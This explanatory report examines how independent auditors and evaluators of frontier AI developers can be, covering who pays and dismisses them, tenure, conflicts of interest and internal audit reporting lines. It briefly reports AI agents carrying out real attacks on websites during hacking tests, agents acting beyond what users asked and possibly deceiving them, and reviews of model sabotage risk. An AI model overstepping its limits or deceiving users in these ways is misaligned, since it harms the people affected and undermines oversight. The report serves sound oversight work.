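# Auditor Independence at AI Developers: Reporting Lines, Tenure Limits and Rotation

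## What an AI audit is and what threatens an auditor's independence

An audit is a systematic check of an organisation in which a qualified person gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. Auditors have examined company accounts for more than a century, and aircraft makers and food producers undergo similar inspections. Auditing is newer to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The people who would rely on an audit of such a company (its customers, its insurers, legislators) usually can't repeat the auditor's work, because the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to read. They have to trust that the auditor was independent, meaning free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and to report it.

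### Audits and evaluations

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations, although people who write about AI often use the two words interchangeably. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit can draw on both, but it is a systematic process that ends in assurance, which is a statement that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets a standard.

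An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI models or safeguards, for example by scoring how well a new model writes working malware. An auditor would then check whether the company ran that test on the version it released, whether its own policy required a safeguard at that score, and whether anyone had switched the safeguard on.

An external auditor comes from an outside organisation. The clearest AI example so far is the review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit) of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR checked the company's written risk assessment rather than scoring a model. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of four AI Assurance Levels they propose for how much confidence an audit can give. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the organisation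 under audit, but they say the upper two levels are not yet feasible. Several of these researchers work at organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the paper's recommendation that developers commission more.

Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks the company's controls and reports to the board, not to the managers it checks. A safety team that tests models for the executives who will release them is not internal audit, however good its tests are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that checks one of its AI agents, a system that acts with little supervision. The agent handles procurement controls. Conventional internal audit in this example consists of the company's own audit team, a second AI agent that helps the team, and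 logs from the AI provider.

The same paper treats independence as a matter of degree and ranks auditors by who controls them. Self-review ranks lowest. A second team in the same reporting line ranks slightly higher, where "reporting line" means whoever receives the findings and has power over the auditor's appointment, budget, pay and removal. Next is a separate organisation paid by the auditee, the category in which Ghanem and Al-Bander place most third-party audits of algorithms today. An auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access, ranks highest. External auditors can therefore differ in how independent they are.

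### Who does the work, and how few they are

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the outside assessors of frontier developers as a "handful of small third-party groups", mostly non-profits, and names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both found safety problems before a release, which developers then fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems, but as competitors they are not disinterested assessors.

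Nobody seems to have counted the people who audit AI developers, but the teams whose size is public are tiny. In October 2026 METR had six researchers inside Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Apollo's team at six people for four months in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None of the four is an accounting firm, though accounting firms have by far the longest experience of auditing.

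Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Whether six is too few depends on the conclusion they sign, since six people can check one written claim with some care but can't vouch for a whole company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs to mirror the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it doesn't have. No existing team comes close to meeting this standard.

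Evaluators have also had little access. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most evaluators saw only what an ordinary user sees, worked under confidential one-off contracts, and examined models far more than the companies that developed them.

Events in 2026 brought these concerns to attention beyond specialists. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, AI agents carried out real attacks on business and government websites while their developers were testing their hacking ability. The best-known incident hit Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught it because the trouble arose much earlier in development, though Apollo was then preparing to offer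 the kind of inside scrutiny it recommends. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed this, and late in the month a voluntary White House accord encouraged AI companies to take on an external auditor or evaluator. CNBC pointed out that these promises left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report.

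### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have had to define independence carefully, because their profession's value depends on it. The most widely used definition, in the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024), has two parts. Independence of mind, which older writing calls independence in fact, means that the auditor can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered.

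An auditor can be independent in mind without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. An evaluator whose sister runs the developer's safety team may write an honest report that no outsider has good reason to trust. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so independence rules mostly govern what is visible, such as contracts, shareholdings and years of service.

AI evaluators already have trouble appearing independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. Such attacks can hurt an evaluator even if all its findings are sound. But they would not automatically succeed under IESBA's test, which imagines a third party who knows the relevant facts and weighs them impartially, so a critic would need more than suspicion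 of the effective altruism label.

### The five threats

IESBA's code lists five kinds of threat to an auditor's independence. An accountant who finds one must remove the circumstance that creates it, apply safeguards to reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. One circumstance can create several threats at once. AI evaluators have no settled equivalent of the code, and Krywko notes that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. But the five categories can be applied to AI audits fairly easily.

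The *self-interest threat* is that a financial or other interest will sway the auditor's judgement. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two bills on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to watching what they say about a developer, "because we want them to let us back in." Their interest is in access at least as much as money. Even a non-profit that charges the developer nothing can't do its work if the developer cuts off contact. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe evaluators as dependent on companies' goodwill.

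A *self-review threat* arises when auditors must judge work that they or their colleagues did earlier. For example, an evaluator might help a developer design a system for monitoring its agents, then assess the same system months later. If it found flaws, it would be criticizing its own work. This example is hypothetical, but Apollo Research's website promotes its own product, Watcher, alongside its research, and Apollo would face this threat if it assessed a developer that relied on Watcher.

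AI can threaten an auditor's independence even when no human has a conflict of interest. Auditors increasingly use AI models as assistants, and Ghanem and Al-Bander cite evidence that models prefer text they would have written themselves. A model that checks the work of a closely related model may therefore approve mistakes it would have made itself.

The *advocacy threat* arises when an auditor promotes a client's position to the point that its objectivity suffers. For example, a developer might ask its evaluator to tell a legislative committee why a new model is safe to release. An evaluator that agrees has publicly taken a side, and would have to contradict its own testimony if it later found a serious flaw. Evaluators can usefully explain their findings to legislators without creating this threat, as long as they don't argue the company's case.

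The *familiarity threat* is the risk that long or close contact makes an auditor too trusting of the auditee. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who move into a developer's offices would get a badge and a desk, enjoy Friday staff drinks, and soon be almost friends with the people they are meant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". These predictions are based on experience, not measurements, but they could come true without anyone being dishonest.

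The last threat is the *intimidation threat*, in which actual or perceived pressure deters the auditor from acting objectively. IESBA gives the example of an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement about how to report a figure. The nearest case at OpenAI involves three employees, whom the company fired in autumn 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public record does not settle who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the pressure would affect evaluators indirectly, because staff would stop telling them things, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

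Some arrangements that weaken independence fit none of the five neatly. The auditors of Pymetrics used what they called a "cooperative audit", in which the company helped frame the questions. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design third-party audits of AI, concludes that this compromised the auditors' independence. Even if auditors report their findings candidly, the company has still influenced what they examined.

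### Finding a problem and reporting it

The five threats describe how an auditor's judgement can bend. They don't show what that costs the people who rely on the report, and for this the standard tool is a definition by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name it as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. It amounts to a product:

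audit quality = chance of finding a problem × chance of reporting it once found

The quality of an audit is the share of serious problems the auditor finds multiplied by the share of those the auditor reports. An expert but timid auditor who finds 90% of the serious problems at a developer but reports only 20% of those produces an audit with a quality of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A brave but ignorant auditor who finds 20% and reports 90% of those produces an audit of the same quality, so each reports 18 out of 100 serious problems.

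A reader could not tell the two reports apart, but the auditors failed for very different reasons. The timid auditor withheld 72 problems he knew about. The ignorant auditor withheld only two but missed another 80, which someone will discover only when they cause harm. More staff and better access would help the ignorant auditor but not the timid one, who needs protection from the client.

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor might keep quiet, in an argument that Simunic and Stein (1986) describe in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Auditors learn a client's business over time, so later audits cost them less. Competition drives them to bid below cost in the first year and earn the money back afterwards. A client who leaves early takes those future profits away, which gives the client leverage. The risk of losing other clients if it gets caught discourages the auditor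 from giving in. DeAngelo therefore concluded that large audit firms, which have more to lose, are more independent. Simunic and Stein were not fully persuaded, objecting that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of *discovering* a problem was vague.

If the argument holds for AI, it is discouraging, because there are only a few frontier developers. An evaluator therefore has few other clients to lose, and each one matters a great deal to it. But the argument is about profits, and a non-profit whose whole standing rests on its reputation for candour may have as much to lose as a large firm.

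Ghanem and Al-Bander's model combines the two factors. It assumes that an internal team reports a fault it has found with a probability of 0.6, and that an AI auditor from the same model family as the agent under audit shares 90% of that agent's blind spots. On those assumptions, the internal audit reveals 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. In half of the fault classes it catches nothing, whatever values one assumes. Because the reporting probability is a multiplier, reporting every fault found would raise the total only to about 10%. Neither input was measured, so the 5.9% is weak evidence about any real audit team. The model does suggest that independence from management can't make up for tools that share the auditee's blind spots.

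Adding more AI auditors of the same kind doesn't help much either. If what any two auditors miss has a correlation of ρ, then *n* auditors are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred auditors are equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above two.

With human auditors, the chance of finding a problem and the chance of reporting it can move in opposite directions. *Outsider Oversight* observes that an auditor who gets to know a firm gains expertise specific to that firm, which makes the auditor more likely to find a problem. Getting to know the firm also creates the familiarity threat, which makes the auditor less likely to report it. Giving evaluators a desk inside the company, or letting them stay for ten years, could therefore make an audit better or worse, depending on which effect is larger.

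## Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor

A developer can financially hurt an auditor who reports a serious problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the difficulty goes beyond the auditor's fee, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report also has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" That risk depends on what the auditor receives from the company and who can take it away.

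### How auditors come to depend on a company

The crudest kind of dependence is a fee that varies with the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues rule this out for AI audits, in line with AEF-1, which they call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. But an auditor paid a flat fee still depends on the company for next year's contract. Auditors know that a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time without giving a reason, so they can feel pressure even if the company never threatens them.

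Some evaluators are already careful about what they say so that they don't lose access to developers' models. Access is harder to replace than a contract, because only the company that built an unreleased model can supply it. METR's founder, who posts online as elizabethbarnes, gave free model access as an example of METR's own conflicting incentives. Several developers let METR use their models for research even when it isn't evaluating anything for them, so an offended developer could set back research unrelated to the audit by withdrawing access.

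A company that also pays its auditor for non-audit services, meaning consulting or other paid work, can punish the auditor less visibly than by dismissing it. If a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and $10 million from helping the developer's customers install its products, the developer can cancel the larger contract and leave the audit alone. Outsiders would see the same auditor in place and conclude that nothing had happened.

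An auditor who owns shares in a developer can lose money by criticizing it, even if the company does not retaliate. If the auditor holds $500,000 of shares and a critical report lowers their price by 10%, the auditor loses $50,000. Guaranteeing the auditor's contract would not prevent this loss.

### What an auditor loses by reporting

A small model shows how some of these pressures combine. Suppose that an auditor has found something bad and knows it. If the auditor reports it, the developer dismisses the auditor with probability *k*. Dismissal costs the auditor a yearly profit of *q* for each of the *T* years it could otherwise have expected to stay. Later profits are worth less than immediate ones, so the model discounts them at a yearly rate of *d*. If the auditor conceals the finding, there is a probability *p* that the truth comes out, which would cost the auditor *L* in lawsuits, lost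 clients and reputation. An auditor who cared only about money would report the finding when

k × q × (1 − (1 + d)^−T) / d < p × L

The left side is the expected cost of reporting and the right side is the expected cost of concealment.

In an invented example, an auditor makes a yearly profit of $2 million from a client, with ten years of work left. Reporting a problem carries a 50% chance of dismissal. Concealing it carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $40 million. At a discount rate of 10%, the future profits are worth about $12.3 million today, so reporting has an expected cost of about $6.1 million. The auditor keeps quiet because concealment has a lower expected cost of 0.1 × $40 million, or $4 million.

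| Years left | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.1m | $4m | Conceal |
| 6 | $4.4m | $4m | Conceal |
| 5 | $3.8m | $4m | Report |
| 3 | $2.5m | $4m | Report |
| 1 | $0.9m | $4m | Report |

The auditor would report with five years left but not with six, which is the arithmetical case for limiting an auditor's tenure. With ten years left, the same auditor would also report if the chance of exposure rose from 10% to 16%, or if the chance of dismissal fell from 50% to 32%.

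A contract that the developer cannot cancel reduces *k* to zero. The left side is then zero however many years the auditor has left, so the pressure disappears without rotation, and the auditor keeps the knowledge of the company that a successor would have to rebuild. This only works if the developer has no say over renewal. Otherwise an auditor in year nine of a guaranteed ten would start to worry about being renewed for another ten. Someone other than the managers under audit would also need the power to remove an auditor who is incompetent or leaks secrets. A developer could still answer requests slowly or send staff who know very little, so the contract would need to guarantee access as well as fees.

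The right side of the inequality is lower for small evaluators, because an auditor can't lose more than it owns and expects to earn. The example assumes that this is $40 million. If it is only $5 million, the expected cost of concealment falls to $0.5 million, and the prospect of losing a single year's work ($0.9 million) would be enough to keep the auditor quiet. Large fines would do little to deter it, because it couldn't pay them.

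The inequality also summarizes DeAngelo's argument that auditors with more clients are more independent. If an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and would lose all of them if anyone exposed a concealment, the loss *L* is *n* times the value of one client. That value cancels from both sides, and the condition becomes *n* > *k*/*p*. With the invented probabilities above, the auditor needs more than five clients for honesty to be more profitable than concealment, and an auditor that worked only for frontier developers would have trouble finding that many.

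For a non-profit that charges nothing, *q* is the value that access has for its research. This value is harder to measure than a fee, but it isn't zero.

### Auditors who don't know they are biased

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that much of the bias in auditing is unconscious rather than calculated. People who would benefit from a particular conclusion tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour, and they sincerely believe they have been fair.

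If this is right, the model leaves out cases where bias may keep an auditor from recognising a problem at all. It covers only what an auditor decides to do after recognising one. Suppose an evaluator reads fifty records of an AI agent doing things its user hadn't asked for. Some might be attempts to deceive the user and others clumsy mistakes. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again next year could lean towards calling the doubtful cases mistakes without deciding to hide anything.

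This seriously weakens the right side of the inequality, because a larger penalty won't deter people who don't believe they are concealing anything. A second team that repeats the tests is still useful, since it can catch a wrong answer whatever caused it. The left side still holds in a changed form, because the more an auditor stands to lose by displeasing a company, the stronger its motive to interpret the evidence favorably. So the objection strengthens the case for taking hiring and firing away from the developer and weakens the case for relying on fines. It also means that a contract nobody can cancel won't remove all of the bias, because an auditor with a guaranteed income can still like the people it audits.

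### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of changing who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there must hire and pay a private firm to audit their pollution each year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, which can close the plant.

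The old system had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove a firm's certification for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (roughly $210–$320 at the time), while a thorough audit cost about 20,000–40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably never took the measurements.

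The researchers took 473 plants, most of them in textiles, and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system. They assigned each of the 233 an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Technical staff from separate institutions then repeated the measurements for a random 20% of the visits, usually about six days later. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the least accurate third of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees and the most accurate third 52,500.

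Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants had only just passed. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the legal limit and the limit, but only 19% of repeat measurements fell in that band. Under the new system, the shares were 39% for auditors and 14% for repeat measurements. The surplus of narrow passes therefore fell from 54 percentage points to 25, although the researchers' own summary gives 60 instead of 54. The researchers found similar improvements for every pollutant they tracked. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also had lower concentrations of pollution than those in the old one.

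This is strong evidence that the package worked, but the experiment can't show which part of it did. Four things changed at once in the first year: who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the results. In terms of the model, random assignment and central payment took away the plant's power to dismiss the auditor, while the repeat measurements made exposure more likely. The higher fee meant an honest auditor could afford to do the work. The accuracy bonus began a year later, when the auditors already had a year's experience of the new system, so comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect either. A government that copied only the central payment might therefore not get the same results as Gujarat.

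The auditors had also volunteered, so they may not have been typical. More applied than the researchers needed, probably because the fee was at the high end of the market.

In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four, at a random half of a larger group of plants. These plants received more citations for violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an inspection was still several steps from a penalty. The extra inspections achieved less than better audit reports did, even though the results of both went to the same regulator.

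The experiment is also evidence against relying on a tenure limit alone. The control plants already had to change auditors after three years, and their auditors misreported anyway. The model suggests that auditors will misreport to protect even a short run of small fees when the risk is low enough. Here a false report carried almost no risk, because the regulator regarded audit reports as useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

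Some of this would be hard to reproduce in AI. A second team can check a smokestack reading within the week, and an evaluator could similarly rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, but no instrument can check whether a company's managers take safety seriously. The fraud in Gujarat also seems to have been mostly deliberate, so the experiment is a better test of the calculating auditor than of Bazerman's sincere but biased one. The plants had reason to clean up because the reports went to an authority that could cut off their water and electricity. If an AI audit goes to nobody with comparable powers, it might become more accurate without making the company any safer.

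### Bond ratings after the issuers began to pay

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, which is closer to an AI auditor's work than measuring smoke is. In 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging the investors who used its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done for several years. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied this change in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012).

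The study compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Before the switch, when issuers already paid Moody's, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's did. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase came among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

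S&P's payment method wasn't assigned at random, so something else about the agency could have changed in the same years. The comparison with Moody's removes anything that affected both agencies equally, such as the state of the economy, and a general change at S&P wouldn't easily explain why its ratings rose mainly where the conflict of interest was greatest. The study does not establish that the earlier, lower ratings were more accurate. Still, it comes closer than Gujarat to isolating the effect of the payer, because S&P changed who paid without also introducing the random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements used in Gujarat.

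Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the credit rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, she said, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. They could do this because they chose the rating agency as well as paying it, so a reform that changed only who pays would leave part of the problem in place.

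### Who could pay for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and developers currently pay for most assessments of frontier AI. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence of how well they work. They want research to start urgently and progress towards a replacement by the end of 2026.

In the largest announced arrangement, the developer still chooses and pays its evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators led by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". CNBC quotes the company as saying,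 "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources." Anthropic had already proposed this in a policy framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The company deserves some credit for arguing against its own arrangement, but no one has yet built the alternative.

METR is the main example of philanthropic funding. It relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, along with support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its earlier policy allowed it to consider gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR also took no payment from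 OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack.

Donations can evidently pay for a serious organisation. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reports, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But METR still gets access to models and large amounts of free computing credit from developers, so donations have removed its dependence on them for fees but not for access.

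An auditor's donors can also raise doubts about its independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A ban on gifts from employees can't fully resolve concerns about personal connections.

Insurers look like good candidates to pay for audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues call them "natural principals for auditing services", meaning that they are well placed to hire auditors and act on what they find. But an insurer has to pay for a loss only up to the amount it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer has no financial reason to pay an auditor to find out whether the worst case would cost $1 billion or $100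 billion. The worst cases are a large part of why people want frontier developers audited. Insurers might still be well suited to pay for audits of more ordinary harms, such as stolen customer data.

Businesses that use AI models, such as hospitals, could also pay for audits, much as investors once paid S&P for credit ratings. These businesses want to know the truth about what they are buying. But once one hospital has paid for an audit, the others would like to read it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The businesses would also care less about harm to people who aren't customers than about harm to themselves.

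An industry pool spreads the cost of audits among developers. Siegel-Singh proposes one funded jointly by companies and governments. If the pool's managers also choose the auditors, no single developer can dismiss an auditor over a bad report. If each developer still chooses its own auditor and the pool only pays the bill, little changes, because the auditor still loses the work if the developer switches to another. Voluntary pools are also weaker when they have few contributors. With four equal contributors, any one of them could remove a quarter of the budget by leaving.

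A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a small levy could support far more auditing than exists today. If developers had a combined revenue of $50 billion (an invented figure), a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, more than three times the contributions METR received in 2024. Developers could still lobby for a lower rate, but they would have to lobby a legislature or an independent administrator, where a campaign to punish one auditor would be easier to notice.

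The state could pay auditors from taxes, choose private auditors for developers to pay, as a California proposal envisages, or employ auditors itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, mostly in American industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that auditors want to be selected again, which gives them an incentive to be lenient if the company selects them and to do good work if a public body does. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of models, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave much of the rest to private auditors under public supervision.

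Their comparison describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which division works best. It also shows that state auditing is demanding, since a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff and public bodies are slow to reallocate resources. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors also do consulting work, so public appointment does not remove every conflict of interest. A government that wants to use a model itself, or wants its country's developers to stay ahead, may be as keen as the developer to see the model released.

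Based on the evidence from Gujarat, the most promising arrangement would combine a levy with an independent body that assigns auditors and pays for repeat tests. Nobody has tried this with a frontier developer.

### Limits on revenue, shares and other business

As long as developers pay their auditors, rules can at least limit how much of an auditor's income comes from any one developer. Other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a similar benchmark but doubt these figures would work, because there are so few frontier developers.

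An auditor whose clients all pay the same fee needs at least seven to keep each below 15% of its income, and at least ten to keep each to 10%. Suppose an auditor's only income is $5 million a year from each of four frontier clients, so that each accounts for 25%. To bring each client's share down to 15%, the auditor would need about $13 million a year from other sources. To reach 10%, it would need $30 million. It could audit smaller AI companies or take on other kinds of work, both of which Brundage and colleagues mention. They also suggest that the threshold might have to be higher, which would be realistic but would relax the rule in the market where auditors have the fewest other clients to fall back on.

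The rule's effect also depends on whose revenue it counts. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees are unlikely to come near 10% of its income. But they could be a much larger share of the income of Faculty, whose staff will lead the work and whose managers might care a great deal about keeping the client. A benchmark applied only to Accenture, the parent company, would miss this.

Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the developer under audit and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. They stop short of a complete ban because so many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies they would audit, often from having worked there. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly. Indirect holdings are harder to deal with, since anyone with a pension in an index fund may own a small stake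 in several developers, though a stake that small is unlikely to sway anyone. The more troubling case is a technical specialist who isn't the lead auditor, holds a large stake and writes the part of the report that nobody else on the team can check. Disclosure warns readers about the stake but doesn't make the specialist's work more reliable.

Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting. More than 100 AI researchers went further in a public letter on 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, pay it according to its findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with it.

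Accenture has trouble with the last of these. Since December 2025 it has had a commercial alliance with Anthropic to bring Claude models to clients in finance, health care and government. Whether that business is "significant" depends on whether one compares it with Accenture's total revenue or with what Accenture hopes to earn from AI. Either way, a report that made Claude look dangerous would make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude to its clients, even if Anthropic never complained.

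## Internal audit teams that report to the board

Internal auditors work for the company they audit, so they can lose their jobs if they offend it, whereas an outside auditor can lose a client. The usual remedy is for the board of directors to take over most of the employer's powers that could be used to silence the auditors, while managers keep the rest.

### Two reporting lines

A chief audit executive leads the internal audit team. The profession's main rules for this job are the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect in January 2025 (Grant Thornton, *New Global Internal Audit Standards*, 2024). Under these rules, the chief audit executive has two reporting lines.

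The internal audit team reports functionally to the board, often through its audit committee. The board authorises the chief audit executive's appointment and removal, and approves the team's charter, plan and budget. Directors also meet the chief audit executive without managers present. The team reports administratively to a manager, preferably the chief executive, on daily matters such as expenses and personnel procedures. Reporting to the chief executive rather than someone lower down gives the auditors enough standing to challenge other senior managers.

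Pay is the weak spot in this arrangement, because the board only gives "input" to senior management on the chief audit executive's performance review and pay. ACCA's *Standard 1100 Independence and objectivity*, guidance from an accountancy body on an earlier version of the rules, calls for the board itself to be engaged in both. A chief executive who can't dismiss an auditor alone can still cut the auditor's pay. After an unwelcome report, for example, the chief executive could halve the chief audit executive's usual $200,000 bonus without the board's approval and blame "communication style".

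The Institute also warns auditors against auditing their own boss. A chief audit executive who reports administratively to the finance chief shouldn't supervise an audit of a treasury that the finance chief runs. The same reasoning would mean that an audit team at a frontier developer shouldn't report administratively to the head of safety if it is to audit safety testing. But the warning covers only executives below the chief executive, who is in charge of everything the team could examine. A team that reports administratively to a chief executive who personally approves model releases therefore still needs to check its own boss.

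### How a bad finding reaches the board

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to repeat its cyberattack tests on the exact version of a model that it releases. The internal audit team checks twelve releases and finds that staff skipped the repeat tests for three. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to report audit results to the board, but managers still have several chances to influence what the directors hear and when.

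Managers can influence an internal audit before it produces any findings. They advise the board on what the audit should cover, so they could argue that release procedures are too technical for auditors. If the board includes the procedures anyway, managers could be slow to hand over the release records. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls such delays interference, and the chief audit executive can complain to the board, but that also takes time.

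*Significance.* Once the auditors have spotted the skipped tests, they must work with management to judge how much the omission matters. Managers might say that the three releases were small updates that couldn't have changed the model's hacking ability. They might be right, and they probably know more about the updates than the auditors do. But auditors are required to report only significant risks as findings, and can choose whether to report lesser ones. A manager who persuades them that the risk is minor may therefore keep the skipped tests out of the report.

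The auditors must discuss any recommendations with the managers responsible. If they disagree, the two sides follow a set procedure for stating their positions and resolving the dispute, and each may attach a statement to the report. During these discussions, an auditor who first recommended that the company's software block any untested release might settle for a reminder to staff.

The chief audit executive, whose pay management sets, approves the final report and decides who receives it. The Institute also expects the chief audit executive to ask senior managers for feedback on the team's performance, and it suggests "stakeholder satisfaction" as one measure. Managers may be satisfied with an audit team because it is tactful and efficient, or because it is lenient with them.

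*Escalation.* Managers might agree with the finding but decide to accept the risk. If the chief audit executive thinks the risk exceeds what the company has said it will tolerate, he or she should talk first to the managers responsible and then to senior management. The matter must go to the board only if those talks fail. The Institute sets no deadline for them, though a company can set its own.

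The chief audit executive must coordinate communications to the board with senior management, and would normally tell managers about private meetings with directors unless they concern a manager's misconduct. Disagreements typically go to senior management first, so that the board also hears management's view. The directors will probably hear about the three skipped tests along with a prepared explanation of why they were harmless.

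Most of these steps have a good reason. Auditors make mistakes, and a board would waste a lot of time if it had to settle every factual dispute. The Institute lists pressure to suppress or change a finding as a possible impairment of independence, and the chief audit executive must tell the board when independence may have suffered. But a director who reads a mild report can't easily tell whether the auditors accepted a good argument or gave in to a bad one.

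Small effects also add up. Five of the six stages come after the auditors have discovered the problem. If a finding had a 90% chance of getting through each of those stages without being weakened, it would have a 59% chance of getting through all five. That is close to the 60% chance that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed an internal team has of reporting a fault, though both figures are guesses.

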